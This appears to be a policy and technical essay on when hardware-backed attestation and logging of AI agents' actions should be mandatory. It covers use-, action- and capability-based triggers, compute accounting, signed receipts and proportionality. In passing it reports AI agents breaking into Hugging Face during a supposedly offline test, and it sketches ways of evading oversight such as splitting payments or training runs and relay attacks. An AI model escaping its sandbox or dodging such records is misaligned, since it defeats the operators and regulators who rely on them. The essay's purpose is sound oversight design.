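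The draft guidelines also limit safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure, which leaves out systems meant only to improve efficiency. A valve controller sold as a way to cut pumping costs might therefore not count. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act two months after the draft appeared, counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, though it excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation.

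If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose and class the system as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help if the advertising suggests otherwise. Oddly, this means an assistant that only ever drafts emails could be high-risk because its brochure shows it ranking job applicants, while an identical model with more careful marketing is not.

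The chain of agents is the case that a use-based trigger handles best. The European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, so a company can't divide a hiring decision among five agents and claim that each performs a narrow procedural task. Components that are truly separate and don't influence the decision can still be exempt. But a chain whose purpose is to pay suppliers isn't covered by the list, however many agents it contains.

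### Action: no credential, no action

A rule could apply based on what an agent is about to do, instead of on how the system was classified in advance. Erik P proposed a rule of this kind in *Response to Consultation*, submitted when the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, consulted on AI in finance. The proposal is one respondent's and not the Board's position. Erik P argues that the Board's draft practices govern institutions but not the actions themselves, although the draft accepts that people can't monitor agents' decisions in real time at scale.

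Erik P, who has filed patent applications on related systems, sums up his approach as "no credential, no action" and models it on the cash machine. When a Citibank customer withdraws $200 from a Bank of America machine, several authorities each check their own condition before any cash comes out, and the banks settle later from the record. An attached submission to NIST, the US standards institute, applies the same idea to AI agents. A checkpoint between the agent and its tools intercepts each high-impact request. It verifies the agent's identity, the scope of its authority, who is accountable, and whether the running model, tools and settings match an approved fingerprint. It then either issues a short-lived token for that one action or refuses, and signs a receipt in both cases.

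The scheme doesn't require the fingerprint to come from a chip. Ordinary software could compute it, but then the bank would have to trust the operator. So the proposal mainly covers when a check and a record are necessary, and leaves open how strong the proof behind them should be.

A trigger based on the action clearly covers the valve, because the proposal lists "valve control" as an example of a physical action. The size of the model and the utility's legal status don't matter. But the same trigger would also cover a radiator valve. Erik P deals with this by sorting deployments into three tiers, with life safety, critical infrastructure and large-scale finance at the top and reversible tasks of limited scope at the bottom. Someone still has to judge the likely consequences of operating each valve, and the EU's list is roughly an attempt to do that in advance.

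The proposal requires extra verification for financial actions above a threshold, but many small payments can add up to a large sum without reaching it. If the threshold were £1,000, an agent could move £200,000 a day in 5,000 payments of £40 without triggering verification. Banks face the same problem when customers split cash deposits to stay below a reporting limit. A workable trigger would add up each account's payments over a day or a month. Totals for each agent wouldn't be enough, because the operator could divide the payments among twenty agents.

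Reversibility isn't a sufficient test either, and a better one is how much harm would remain after everyone had tried to put things right. Erik P wants extra verification for actions that can't be undone, and observes that undoing is a mature process for financial transactions, rare for emails and publications, and impossible for physical movements. This scale overstates how reversible payments are, since a cryptocurrency transfer has no bank in the middle to reverse it. Used alone, it would also require stronger checks for an emailed lunch invitation than for a bank transfer, even though the invitation would leave almost no lasting harm. If an action flooded a street, most of the damage would remain.

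Some actions look harmless but matter because of what happens next. An agent might replace a supplier's account number in a database with a thief's. The company can easily reverse the edit, but unless it does so before the next payment, the money will go to the thief, even if a person makes the payment. A trigger based on each action separately would put the most scrutiny on the payment and the least on the edit.

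A trigger based on actions would miss the credit-scoring model entirely, because the model only produces a number and a human loan officer refuses the loan. A lawmaker could fix this by counting any assessment of a person as an action, but would then need a list of the assessments that matter, such as the one in Annex III.

Only the last agent in the chain, which makes the final request, is visible at the checkpoint. Erik P's receipts include hashes of the inputs that influenced the action, so an investigator can trace the instruction back one step, and further if the earlier agents kept matching records. If they didn't, the investigation may stop short of the instruction's source, as it would have if the only record had come from the OpenAI subagent that received the looser instruction about monitoring.

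### Capability: compute, revenue and test results

A third approach is to base the requirement on the model's capability. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models this way, rather than by use, as the European Parliament note explains. Nobody can determine a model's capability by inspecting its weights, so lawmakers use proxies.

The most common threshold is based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Another is based on revenue. New York's RAISE Act applies to large frontier developers that take in more than $500 million a year. A rule could also use test results directly.

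None of the three thresholds covers the model that controls the valve, which can flood a street even though it is simple enough to run on a cheap controller. They normally wouldn't cover the credit-scoring model either. In the chain of agents, a threshold might cover the large model that plans the work but not the small one that carries it out. All three cover the email drafter, which seems clearly mistaken.

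A capability trigger still has some merit, because the use and action triggers both depend on a system staying within the job it was given. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test without internet access. A weak model that drafts emails will go on drafting emails, but a very capable one with a browser and a command line might do things that no one listed. Recording each draft would not guard against this. The operator would need to record activity through every route out of the drafting program: network connections, new processes and messages to other agents. Capability is a fairly good guide to how much of an agent's surroundings the recorder should cover, but a poor guide to which of its tasks are important.

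Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the previous decade. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold set at ten times the largest existing run would cover the leading models after that time and ordinary ones a few years later. But better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute and stay under the threshold.

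Test results measure ability more directly, but they change even faster. In March 2025 METR found that the "time horizon" of AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months from 2024. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model's horizon was then about an hour, so a rule for models with a horizon above eight hours would have covered nothing on the market. At the faster pace, models would reach eight hours in a year, and even a threshold ten times the best model's horizon would last only about 13 months. The tasks are also mostly in software, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that a model can run a water network well.

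A revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly and is easy to audit. But it measures the developer rather than the system, and a small firm with little revenue can download and run a strong model.

### Verifying how a model was trained

A compute threshold works only if someone other than the developer can find out how much compute went into a model, since developers near the threshold have a reason to report a low figure. Research on this problem uses many of the same chip features as attestation, and people easily confuse the two, but it is about how a model was trained, not what the model did afterwards.

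O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of an August 2024 workshop, describe several such mechanisms. The most relevant here is *compute accounting*. A meter on each chip, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, counts clock cycles or another measure of work. The chip signs the count, much as a TPM signs a quote, and adding up the counts gives the total compute for a training run. Other certificates might show that a job was AI training rather than another kind of computing, that the developer avoided a certain dataset, or that it ran a certain safety test.

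Accurate counts from each chip aren't enough if the developer leaves some chips out of the total, so O'Gara and colleagues also consider how to verify which chips worked together. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so a manufacturer could build fixed groups of chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to the outside. Or each chip could check the cryptographic identity of the chips around it and connect to no more than a set number of them, which a regulator could raise or lower.

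A third mechanism verifies where a chip is, mainly to enforce export controls. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may have caused the delay. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that need a licence to run. The licence would be a key that expires after a certain amount of computation, so the owner would have to get another from the regulator.

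Sensors for power draw and temperature have such wide margins of error that they work best for detecting large violations, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student research project that surveys the field. Classifying workloads by their power patterns can distinguish training a model from running it, but not one deployment from another. That may be good enough to catch an undeclared training run on thousands of chips, but it doesn't help an auditor investigate a single payment.

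The hash of the model's weights can link the two kinds of evidence. Ruiloba Portilla describes certificates that a given model came from particular code and data, and certificates that a given output came from a particular model. Suppose a training certificate shows that the file with a certain hash took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce, and an action record shows that the file with the same hash made a payment. A bank that reads both can tell that a model above the 10²⁶ line made the payment. The action record alone would give the bank the hash but no information about compute. A capability trigger would therefore need this link to training verification, unless everyone accepts the developer's own compute figure.

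It would also have the same weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could spread a training run over several data centres or cloud companies so that no verifier sees the total, or add irrelevant computation to disguise it. Training methods that need less communication between sites would make splitting a run easier. The researchers list what to measure, and how to use secure enclaves across many GPUs at once, as open research questions. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it a little further for a particular job, also changes its weights and therefore its hash, so the adapted model would need its own certificate that leads back to the original. To avoid the requirement, a company could fine-tune a large model slightly and present the result as a new model of unknown origin.

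### Distrust of the operator

Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* bases the requirement on distrust of the operator instead. AGT, Microsoft's toolkit for governing AI agents, has three levels of conformance. Only the highest, Advanced, requires the operator to seal its signing key in hardware, and Microsoft describes that level as necessary where "the regulator or counterparty cannot trust the operator".

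Distrust of the operator fits what the hardware can do better than the other triggers do. A hardware-backed record improves on an ordinary signed log mainly by showing which software held the signing key. This matters if the operator might have swapped the model or altered the logging program, or let an intruder do so. If nobody has any such doubt, the extra proof won't change anyone's trust in the record, even when the action is a large payment or the opening of a dangerous valve.

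Distrust is hard to turn into a rule. Few operators will declare themselves untrustworthy, and a regulator that published a list of companies it distrusts would often be sued. Microsoft's page is inconsistent on this point. Its summary table gives "regulated industries" as a reason for the Advanced level, but a bank is in a regulated industry whether or not anyone distrusts it.

It would be more practical to ask whether the operator could gain from a false record and is in a position to make one. Neither question requires judging anyone's character. Ruiloba Portilla gives a commercial example, in which an AI company quietly serves a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for, and they have no reliable way to notice. The credit-scoring case can be similar. If the bank had one model tested for discrimination and another makes it more money, a rejected applicant has reason to want proof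 of which one was running. A company has little reason to falsify the records of an agent that spends the company's own money, except perhaps to mislead the tax authorities, but it has more reason if the agent spends clients' money.

In a chain of agents, distrust of the operator matters most where one company's agent takes instructions from another's. A company can inspect its own agents, but it has only the other firm's word for what that firm is running. Attestation at that boundary is more useful than attestation at every step inside either company.

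Before an accident, the regulator may trust the water company completely, and the company has no motive to lie about routine valve movements. After a flood, it has a strong motive to lie, and by then it's too late to ask for better records. If the company deposits the latest hash of its log with an outside party every hour, it can't rewrite last week's entries without being caught. This is cheaper than attestation hardware and works on any machine. A chip adds protection when the software might write a false record in the first place.

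Some of the operators that others have most reason to distrust house their own machines and could attack the chips physically, which is the technology's weak point. O'Gara and colleagues want chips that can resist tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and treat this as a problem for further research. Ruiloba Portilla adds that nobody can patch a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. A rule based on distrust would therefore also have to specify who may house the machine.

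Distrust of the operator is more useful for setting the strength of the proof than for identifying which actions matter, since even a widely distrusted company takes trivial actions such as sending lunch invitations. A list of uses and a running total of possible harm should first determine what the operator must record. Under this approach, the water company would log every movement of the valve and deposit the hashes outside the company, but would not need a special chip. The firm whose agent spends clients' money in £40 instalments would need the chip as well, even though no single payment would justify an audit.

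## The case for requiring it in every high-stakes use

Under a uniform mandate, the water company would need the special chip too. So would every other operator whose use of AI counts as high-stakes, whether or not anyone doubts its honesty. The argument for such a rule has six premises:

1. An operator's own log is testimony from an interested party.
2. Nobody can predict which actions will lead to a dispute or an accident, so the evidence has to exist beforehand.
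3. When agents work in a chain, a gap in one agent's evidence weakens the evidence for the whole chain.
4. If adoption is voluntary, the operators who most need checking will stay out.
5. Accountability works badly when people add it to a system later.
6. One rule is easier to enforce than many grades.

Each of these arguments has some merit, but most of them support requiring good records more strongly than they support requiring hardware to prove those records. A uniform mandate is justified only if both requirements are.

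### The operator's log as testimony

Sokolov writes that in any self-report "the witness is also the suspect". The company that paid the supplier also wrote the log of the payment, and it stands to lose if the log shows an untested model. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes TEEs, similarly described contracts and cloud providers' certifications to the UK government as governance assurances, which can't prove what a machine was running.

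Some support comes from people who don't sell chips. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found that claimants with good cases often settle or lose because the decisive facts are hidden in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. Developers and deployers resist disclosing them. This is mainly a problem of access, though, and a claimant who can't get the log gains nothing from knowing that a chip signed it. A duty to disclose would have to come first, and the hardware would then help show whether the disclosed log was genuine.

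Software can also put some distance between the witness and the suspect. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that conferences should eventually demand signed proof that the numbers in a paper came from a real computation. They built a tool for this, K-Veritas, which also records the actions of AI agents. It watches an experiment from outside, hashes the code and the output, and samples the use of the processor and memory every second. It then sends a single hash to a separate service, which signs it, so the researcher never holds the signing key. For the attackers that the scheme covers, Keita and Homan state its guarantee as

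Pr[a record passes verification but differs from what the tool observed] ≤ ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the chance of forging a signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. Both are practically zero. But the guarantee is only about what the tool observed. Someone who controls the operating system can feed the tool false readings, and the record will then match a false observation perfectly.

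Keita and Homan acknowledge this and name hardware-backed attestation as the next step. Until then, they argue, fraud is at least harder, because a cheat now has to run a real computation or compromise the core of an operating system, where a text editor used to be enough. That is a serious obstacle for a lone researcher with a deadline, but much less of one for a company that administers its own servers. This weakness is probably the best reason to back the log with a hardware chip.

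Misconduct by AI operators may be rare compared with plain error. There are no good figures for operators, but Keita and Homan cite some for scientists. In a meta-analysis of surveys, about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, and about 14% said they had seen a colleague falsify data. A review of machine-learning research found 294 papers with data leakage, a mistake in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes the results look better than they are. These figures count different things, so they don't give a ratio of misconduct to error. Still, a signed record would not have corrected any of the 294 papers, because the computations really did produce the reported numbers.

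Suppose that 2% of disputed AI records were false. Out of 1,000 disputes, the hardware would matter for 20 and an honest log would be enough for the rest, but the auditor can't tell in advance which are which. Keita and Homan similarly point out that verification protects honest researchers, whose results currently have the same standing as fabricated ones. An honest operator could benefit in the same way, but that is a reason to buy the chip voluntarily. Requiring everyone to use it is justified only if false records do enough damage to outweigh the burden on the honest majority.

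### Evidence before the dispute

California, New York and Illinois require developers of advanced AI models to report certain safety incidents. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. After an accident, an investigator may therefore have only what the company happened to save.

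The need to reconstruct what an agent did is a strong argument for recording its actions before anyone knows which ones will matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions after the fact. It asks developers to record the agent's inputs, tool calls and rejected plans, and deployers to fit the logging to the agent's operational context.

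Keita and Homan add a condition they call completeness, which means the system must not let an action take effect until a record of it exists. Instructing the agent to log its own actions isn't enough, because a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. In the payment example, the recorder would write and sign an entry containing the payment instruction, and only then release it to the bank. It would need a second entry to record whether the money arrived.

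AEGIS (2026), a draft standard for AI agents, applies much the same idea to everything an agent does. It requires a signed record of every action, including those the system refuses, and the system must deny any action for which it can't produce a record. But ordinary digital signatures satisfy the draft, without a chip. An operator can therefore have all the evidence ready beforehand without proving what software wrote it.

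The premise does apply to hardware in one respect, because a TPM signs only what its registers hold now. An operator that collected no quotes in April can't obtain April's quotes in December, so it can't wait for a dispute before buying the chip. But a regulator only has to predict which operators could gain from a false record, not individual disputes.

A mandate for TEEs could also reduce the evidence available after an accident. The Confidential Computing Consortium concedes in *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* that many monitoring tools work by inspecting a program's memory, which a TEE is designed to prevent. The machine's host also can't measure the protected program while it runs. The Consortium says that operators must use other monitoring methods. If those methods record only what someone thought of beforehand, investigators of an unforeseen accident might have less evidence than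 they would from an ordinary server. TPMs don't have this drawback because they don't isolate programs.

### The weakest link in a chain of agents

If agents from five companies handle an order one after another, and each company can prove its part 95% of the time, the whole chain is provable only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), assuming the failures are independent. With ten companies, the figure falls to about 60%. One careless company also weakens the evidence the careful ones paid for, which is a standard reason to regulate everyone in a group.

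*AI Identity* (2026) says that when one company's agent delegates work to another's, both companies' audit systems have to produce matching records of the delegation and its scope. The Consortium goes further in its US submission, saying that "every inter-agent interaction" must use a protocol that includes remote attestation. It worries about the "confused deputy", an agent that a compromised partner tricks into sharing a secret or sensitive data. With attestation, an agent could check its partner's code before sharing anything.

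Much of this checking can happen when one agent hands work to the next, without anyone watching every step. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that every successful action should produce a signed receipt, which the rules for a later action can require. For example, a payment agent might have to present a warehouse agent's delivery receipt before it could pay the supplier. The system decides by applying fixed rules to recorded facts, so an outsider can repeat the decision exactly, which is usually impossible with a language model's output. When a decision depends on a calculation, the agent can run approved code and submit either a proof from a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't require a TEE.

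A receipt from the warehouse company's software could be false. Attestation at the boundary between the two companies would help guard against that. Requiring it at every link would still leave a gap at the start of many chains, because the first link is often an email or a paper invoice from someone who runs no AI system.

The tools for attesting at boundaries are not reliable yet either. One approach, attested TLS, adds attestation to the protocol that secures web connections. The Consortium admits that existing versions vary significantly in quality and that some are open to known attacks. In a relay attack, for instance, an impostor passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine elsewhere and presents that machine's answer as its own. AEGIS does not yet specify how to link records from different systems, which it leaves to a later version.

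### The operators who would not volunteer

Optional checks have a poor record in computer science. Many conferences invite authors to submit their code for testing but don't penalize those who decline. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and 44% of those packages ran, so about 18% of the papers had something that worked. Committees set up to evaluate the submissions made no statistically significant difference. The study didn't measure dishonesty, but it shows how little people may do when a check is voluntary.

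Competition could make this worse for AI operators. Ruan (2026) argues in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* that careful agents lose out when safety is voluntary, because they are slower and cost more to run. Ruan proposes an economy of agents in which all work runs in attested TEEs. If every competitor had to pay for the same protection, nobody would gain by skipping it.

An operator who means to break the law may ignore the mandate too. A fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a private computer won't send attestation quotes to a regulator. Only recipients that insist on a valid record, as a bank might, could keep the fraudster out. The mandate would most affect companies that wouldn't buy the hardware voluntarily but would obey a rule. That group may be large, but it doesn't include the worst operators, whom the premise was supposed to bring in.

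Operators can also face pressure without a general mandate. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 comments that companies, trade groups and researchers sent to NIST, and warn that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". Courts may use a published standard to decide whether a company was negligent, government buyers may demand it, and insurers may ask about it before issuing a policy. These pressures would achieve much of what a mandate would for companies that have government contracts or careful insurers, but they would have little effect on companies with neither, where the case for compulsion is strongest.

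### Building it in now or adding it later

*The Human Root of Trust* (2026) states the fifth premise most boldly: "accountability retrofitted is accountability broken." The paper argues that the internet's builders missed their chance to build identity into its foundations, and that society has suffered the consequences ever since. It argues that AI agents offer a second chance, but only until their infrastructure is established.

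The history of Certificate Transparency counts against the claim that retrofitting fails. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents do on people's own computers, cites this system of public, append-only logs, which protects billions of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Engineers added the logs in the 2010s, long after websites had started to use certificates, and the logs work well. Major browsers also made them compulsory in practice by rejecting certificates that weren't logged, which supports the claim that good security sometimes needs a rule for everyone.

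Acting too early also risks fixing immature technology in law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the attestation that cloud companies sell today with the kind that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the machines. It finds the gap substantial, though narrowing. Most high-stakes uses don't face such an attacker, but simpler parts are missing too. The Consortium told NIST that standards for attesting a processor and its attached GPU as one system were not fully defined. In its UK submission, it asked for research to make attestation reports from AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA interoperable.

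A legislature could leave the choice of technology to a standards body, but according to Wallsten and Lam, that only moves the risk. If NIST chose a design for identifying agents, every other firm would have to build against it, and the firm behind it would gain a lasting advantage. Wallsten and Lam think the market is currently too fragmented for any one firm to dictate the choice.

A mandate with a late start date would partly answer this objection. Keita and Homan propose making attestation for research papers first optional, then expected and finally required, which they estimate would take three to eight years. Their tool only requires researchers to add a short prefix to the command that starts an experiment, so a rule that made hospitals and water companies change their hardware could hardly be phased in faster. The early phases would at least show which parts fail in practice before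 the law depended on them.

### One rule or many grades

A single standard gives an overworked regulator less to check. Where the law has several grades, an operator can save money by arguing that it belongs in a lower one, and somebody has to check the argument. The exemptions in the EU's AI Act show how much room operators can have to do this. Keita and Homan also argue from fairness that verification should not depend on who someone is or how famous their laboratory is.

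But a uniform mandate still has one boundary, between high-stakes uses and all others, and an operator that crosses it would take on the full burden at once. An operator just above the line would have more reason to fight its classification than one facing a small step between grades. The rule would also need to specify what the machine measures, how fresh the evidence must be, who verifies it and where the machine is located. If it left these open, operators could all comply and still produce evidence of very different strength. But some requirements would make no sense if they were identical for a valve controller and a GPU cluster.

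Even people who want universal coverage propose more than one level of requirements. Keita and Homan would let industrial laboratories worried about secrecy report only final results, dates, software versions and random seeds, with the option of stricter tiers. The Consortium asks the US government to define a standard for "Level X Confidentiality", which implies there would be other levels.

### Who wants what

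The proposals that come closest to a uniform mandate mostly ask for something else:

| Proposal | What it would cover | Is special hardware necessary? | Proposer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Sensitive AI systems, all dealings between agents, and the keys of agents that handle money | Yes | Members sell the chips and cloud services |
| *The Human Root of Trust* | Every action by an agent | No | None apparent; the paper is in the public domain |
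| Keita and Homan | Results in all empirical computer science papers, with an extension to agents | Not yet | They built a tool that does it |
| AEGIS | Every action by an agent | No | A company's name is on the draft |
| Ruan | All work in a proposed economy of agents | Yes | The system would run on its own crypto token |

The Confidential Computing Consortium has the most political weight. In *Securing the Agentic Future*, a summary of its two submissions, it says that hardware-enforced trust "must become a foundational layer of AI infrastructure". The submissions are mostly about stopping cloud companies and intruders from reading users' data or copying valuable models. In the UK one, the Consortium also proposes the technology as digital rights management for models. Under "Level X", an AI provider would be technically unable to see its users' data. The Consortium does not ask in either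 submission for hardware-backed records of what agents do.

Its firmest request, made in the US submission, covers only AI agents that can make financial transactions. It calls for policies requiring these agents to hold their keys in a TEE or in a security module validated to a US government standard. This would make the keys hard to steal, but an intruder who had taken over the agent could still request a signature from the hardware for a transaction. The UK submission acknowledges that isolation doesn't prevent attackers from planting malicious instructions in an agent's memory.

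The members have an obvious commercial interest. Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) names Arm, Intel, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the founding premier members, and TechRadar's *AMD and Nvidia agree on the need for this vital new technology* reported that AMD and NVIDIA joined the following year. Premier members get a voting seat on the consortium's governing board. In its section on "Market Viability", the UK submission tells the government that regulatory enforcement increasingly drives adoption. The technical claims may still be right, and chip makers are well placed to know what their chips can do, but their commercial interest is a reason to look for the same recommendation from somebody who wouldn't profit from it.

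*The Human Root of Trust*, whose slogan is "Every agent must trace to a human", proposes a system that checks each action against a person's authorisation beforehand and issues a signed receipt afterwards. The paper names no author, but Eduardo Vega, a security engineer, said in a Hacker News discussion that he wrote it. Another participant objected that proving a human authorised an agent to handle an inbox doesn't show that this person agreed to every deletion and reply.

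The paper allows two ways to build the system. The "hardware-native" path uses the security chip and the fingerprint or face reader in a person's own device, while the "open" path uses keys managed by software. According to the paper, both produce the same receipt. The open path gives weaker proof, however, because the operator can change the program that uses the keys. Even the hardware path mainly covers the device on which the person gives permission. If the agent runs on a company's server, proof that the phone is genuine doesn't show which model the server had loaded.

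Some independent groups do support compulsory rules. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in September 2026, would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents and would require federal agencies and contractors to apply them. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), organisations should have something better than "a vendor's word" for verifying who built and runs an agent. The advocacy groups AI Policy Network and Alliance for Secure AI back the bill, as do three companies that sell security or internet services. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards should also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. Neither account mentions requiring special chips.

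Most comments to NIST lean against a new mandate. Wallsten and Lam found that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks, and they list Microsoft, a founder of the Consortium, among those making it. Trade associations generally wanted voluntary guidance that varies with risk. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned that "overly prescriptive or blanket" rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. Its members would bear some of the costs of a mandate, so they have a stake in the question, as do the chip makers who are enthusiastic about the technology. Sokolov, who declares no competing interests and had no outside funding, makes the technical case for hardware-backed records but does not call for requiring them, and writes that the software record alone is enough for many accountability questions.

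## Whether the requirement is proportionate: lighter evidence, costs and benefits

If a software record can settle many disputes about what an AI system did, a rule that requires a chip for all of them will sometimes make operators pay for hardware they don't need. Under EU law, the principle of proportionality requires the EU's institutions to adopt only measures that are suitable, necessary and balanced. The principle doesn't bind a private customer drafting a contract, but it makes sense to ask the same questions there.

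Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain the three terms. A measure is *suitable* if it consistently serves a legitimate aim to at least a minimum degree. It is *necessary* if nothing less restrictive would work equally well. It is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. A rule that imposes little burden can still fail if a less restrictive one would work equally well, and a rule with no substitute can fail if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Courts leave regulators some discretion when the assessment is complex and depends on evidence.

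Whether attestation is suitable depends on the rule's aim. A hardware-backed record does very little to stop fraudsters from tricking payment agents with false invoices, because it would accurately record a payment that still went to the wrong account. It helps a lot in stopping operators from passing off one model as another, provided that somebody measures the model file and checks the nonce. If a law's only stated aim were "AI safety", it would be hard to test whether attestation was suitable.

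### Starting light and asking for more

Mougan and colleagues wrote about evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and not about attestation, but a regulator deciding how much testing to demand has much the same problem as one deciding how much proof to demand. Their paper came out of workshops at the European Commission's AI Office, and its authors include staff from that office, the EU's Joint Research Centre and RAND, a US research organisation. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) cautions that Mougan and colleagues' paper doesn't represent the AI Office's views.

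Mougan and colleagues plot each option by its burden and its effectiveness. An option lies on the frontier if no other option is at least as effective with less burden. The necessity test rules out options that are not on the frontier, and the balancing test selects one of those that remain. The burden includes money, staff time and intrusion into the business, and the regulator should weigh it against the company's size.

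Their worked example compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model strong hints. BountyBench is closer to real conditions but takes more effort to set up, and CyberGym covers the most flaws but costs the most. None of the three makes the others redundant, so a regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval. A model that fails even with hints is unlikely to succeed without them. Passing shows little, so the regulator can then move on to a harder test.

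Signed logs are similarly one-sided evidence. A broken hash chain is good evidence that somebody tampered with the log, but an intact chain doesn't rule out tampering by an operator who holds the signing key. A regulator can give the same model a harder test later, but nobody can collect attestation quotes retroactively. Starting with lighter evidence and requiring attestation once an operator arouses suspicion therefore works for that operator's future actions, but not for the action that aroused the suspicion.

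Safety engineers often use another standard, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Parts of the AI Act can be read this way, although it doesn't use the phrase. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Act repeatedly refers to the state of the art. On this reading, the duty grows as protection gets cheaper, so an operator that can reasonably do without attestation today might not be able to in a few years.

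Proportionality limits what the regulator can require, while ALARP obliges the operator to reduce risk. A chip that costs slightly more than it saves could pass both tests, because its burden doesn't *clearly* outweigh its benefit and its cost isn't *grossly* disproportionate. A regulator therefore has some room to require hardware even when its costs slightly exceed its benefits.

### Lighter ways to get evidence

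The result of the necessity test depends on what else could do the job. The lightest alternative is a signed, hash-chained log. Rotzin (2026), in *AFiR*, describes a commercial service that signs a receipt before and after each tool call, on ordinary servers, in 0.785 milliseconds per signature. The service can also sign a "model manifest", a statement of which weights and settings are in use. Rotzin lists this as protection against model substitution, which seems overstated. As Rotzin accepts, the manifest is only as reliable as the operator's control of its keys, so it protects against outsiders but not against a dishonest operator.

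**A public append-only log** makes it harder to rewrite or delete entries later, but it doesn't show that they were true in the first place. The log hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. To prove that an entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root. For a log of a million entries, this takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Independent witnesses sign the root, so the operator can't easily show different versions to different people.

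A public log's answer to a query can also leave out entries. An auditor who asks for every entry about one agent may get ten valid entries when there are twenty. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that each of the ten would pass every cryptographic check. To guard against this, the auditor could download the whole log, query several independent logs, or require a signed statement that the answer is complete.

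**Receipts from the other side** are written by the service that receives an agent's request, rather than by the company running the agent. In Figuera's Sello protocol, the service signs a receipt with its own key and publishes it in encrypted form to a public log. For the £40,000 payment, the bank would sign a statement of what instruction it received and whether the payment succeeded. The company couldn't forge or alter that statement, even with full control of its own servers. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop and checking one took 0.28, not counting the delay of sending it to a log. Each receipt is 467 bytes, so an agent making 5,000 payments a day would produce less than a gigabyte of receipts a year.

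Signed receipts from the service are probably the best substitute for hardware when the dispute is about what happened, since a bank can tell whether it sent the money more reliably than the company can from its own server. But the bank can't tell which model wrote the instruction. If the agent acts somewhere that issues no receipts, there will be no record, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Figuera acknowledges that no services have adopted the protocol and that they have little reason to. A mandate could change this, and for payments it would require banks to sign information they already keep.

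**Custody by a third party** means that an outside company receives each record, or a copy of the model, as soon as it exists. The operator can't then edit that copy, although a careless custodian can lose it and a dishonest one can collude with the operator. The custodian doesn't know whether a record was true when it arrived. Keeping a copy of the approved model is more interesting because an auditor could run it later.

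### Running the model again

Exact repetition usually fails, because of the rounding differences between runs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, show that an approximate repetition can be enough. To pick each token (a word or piece of a word), many systems add random noise to the model's raw scores and choose the highest total:

total = raw score + temperature × noise

The temperature controls how much the noise matters. If the auditor has the seed that generated the noise, both runs use the same noise and only rounding can make their outputs differ. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they differed, the auditor measured how far the operator's token fell below the auditor's first choice. This gap is small in honest runs and larger when the model has been changed.

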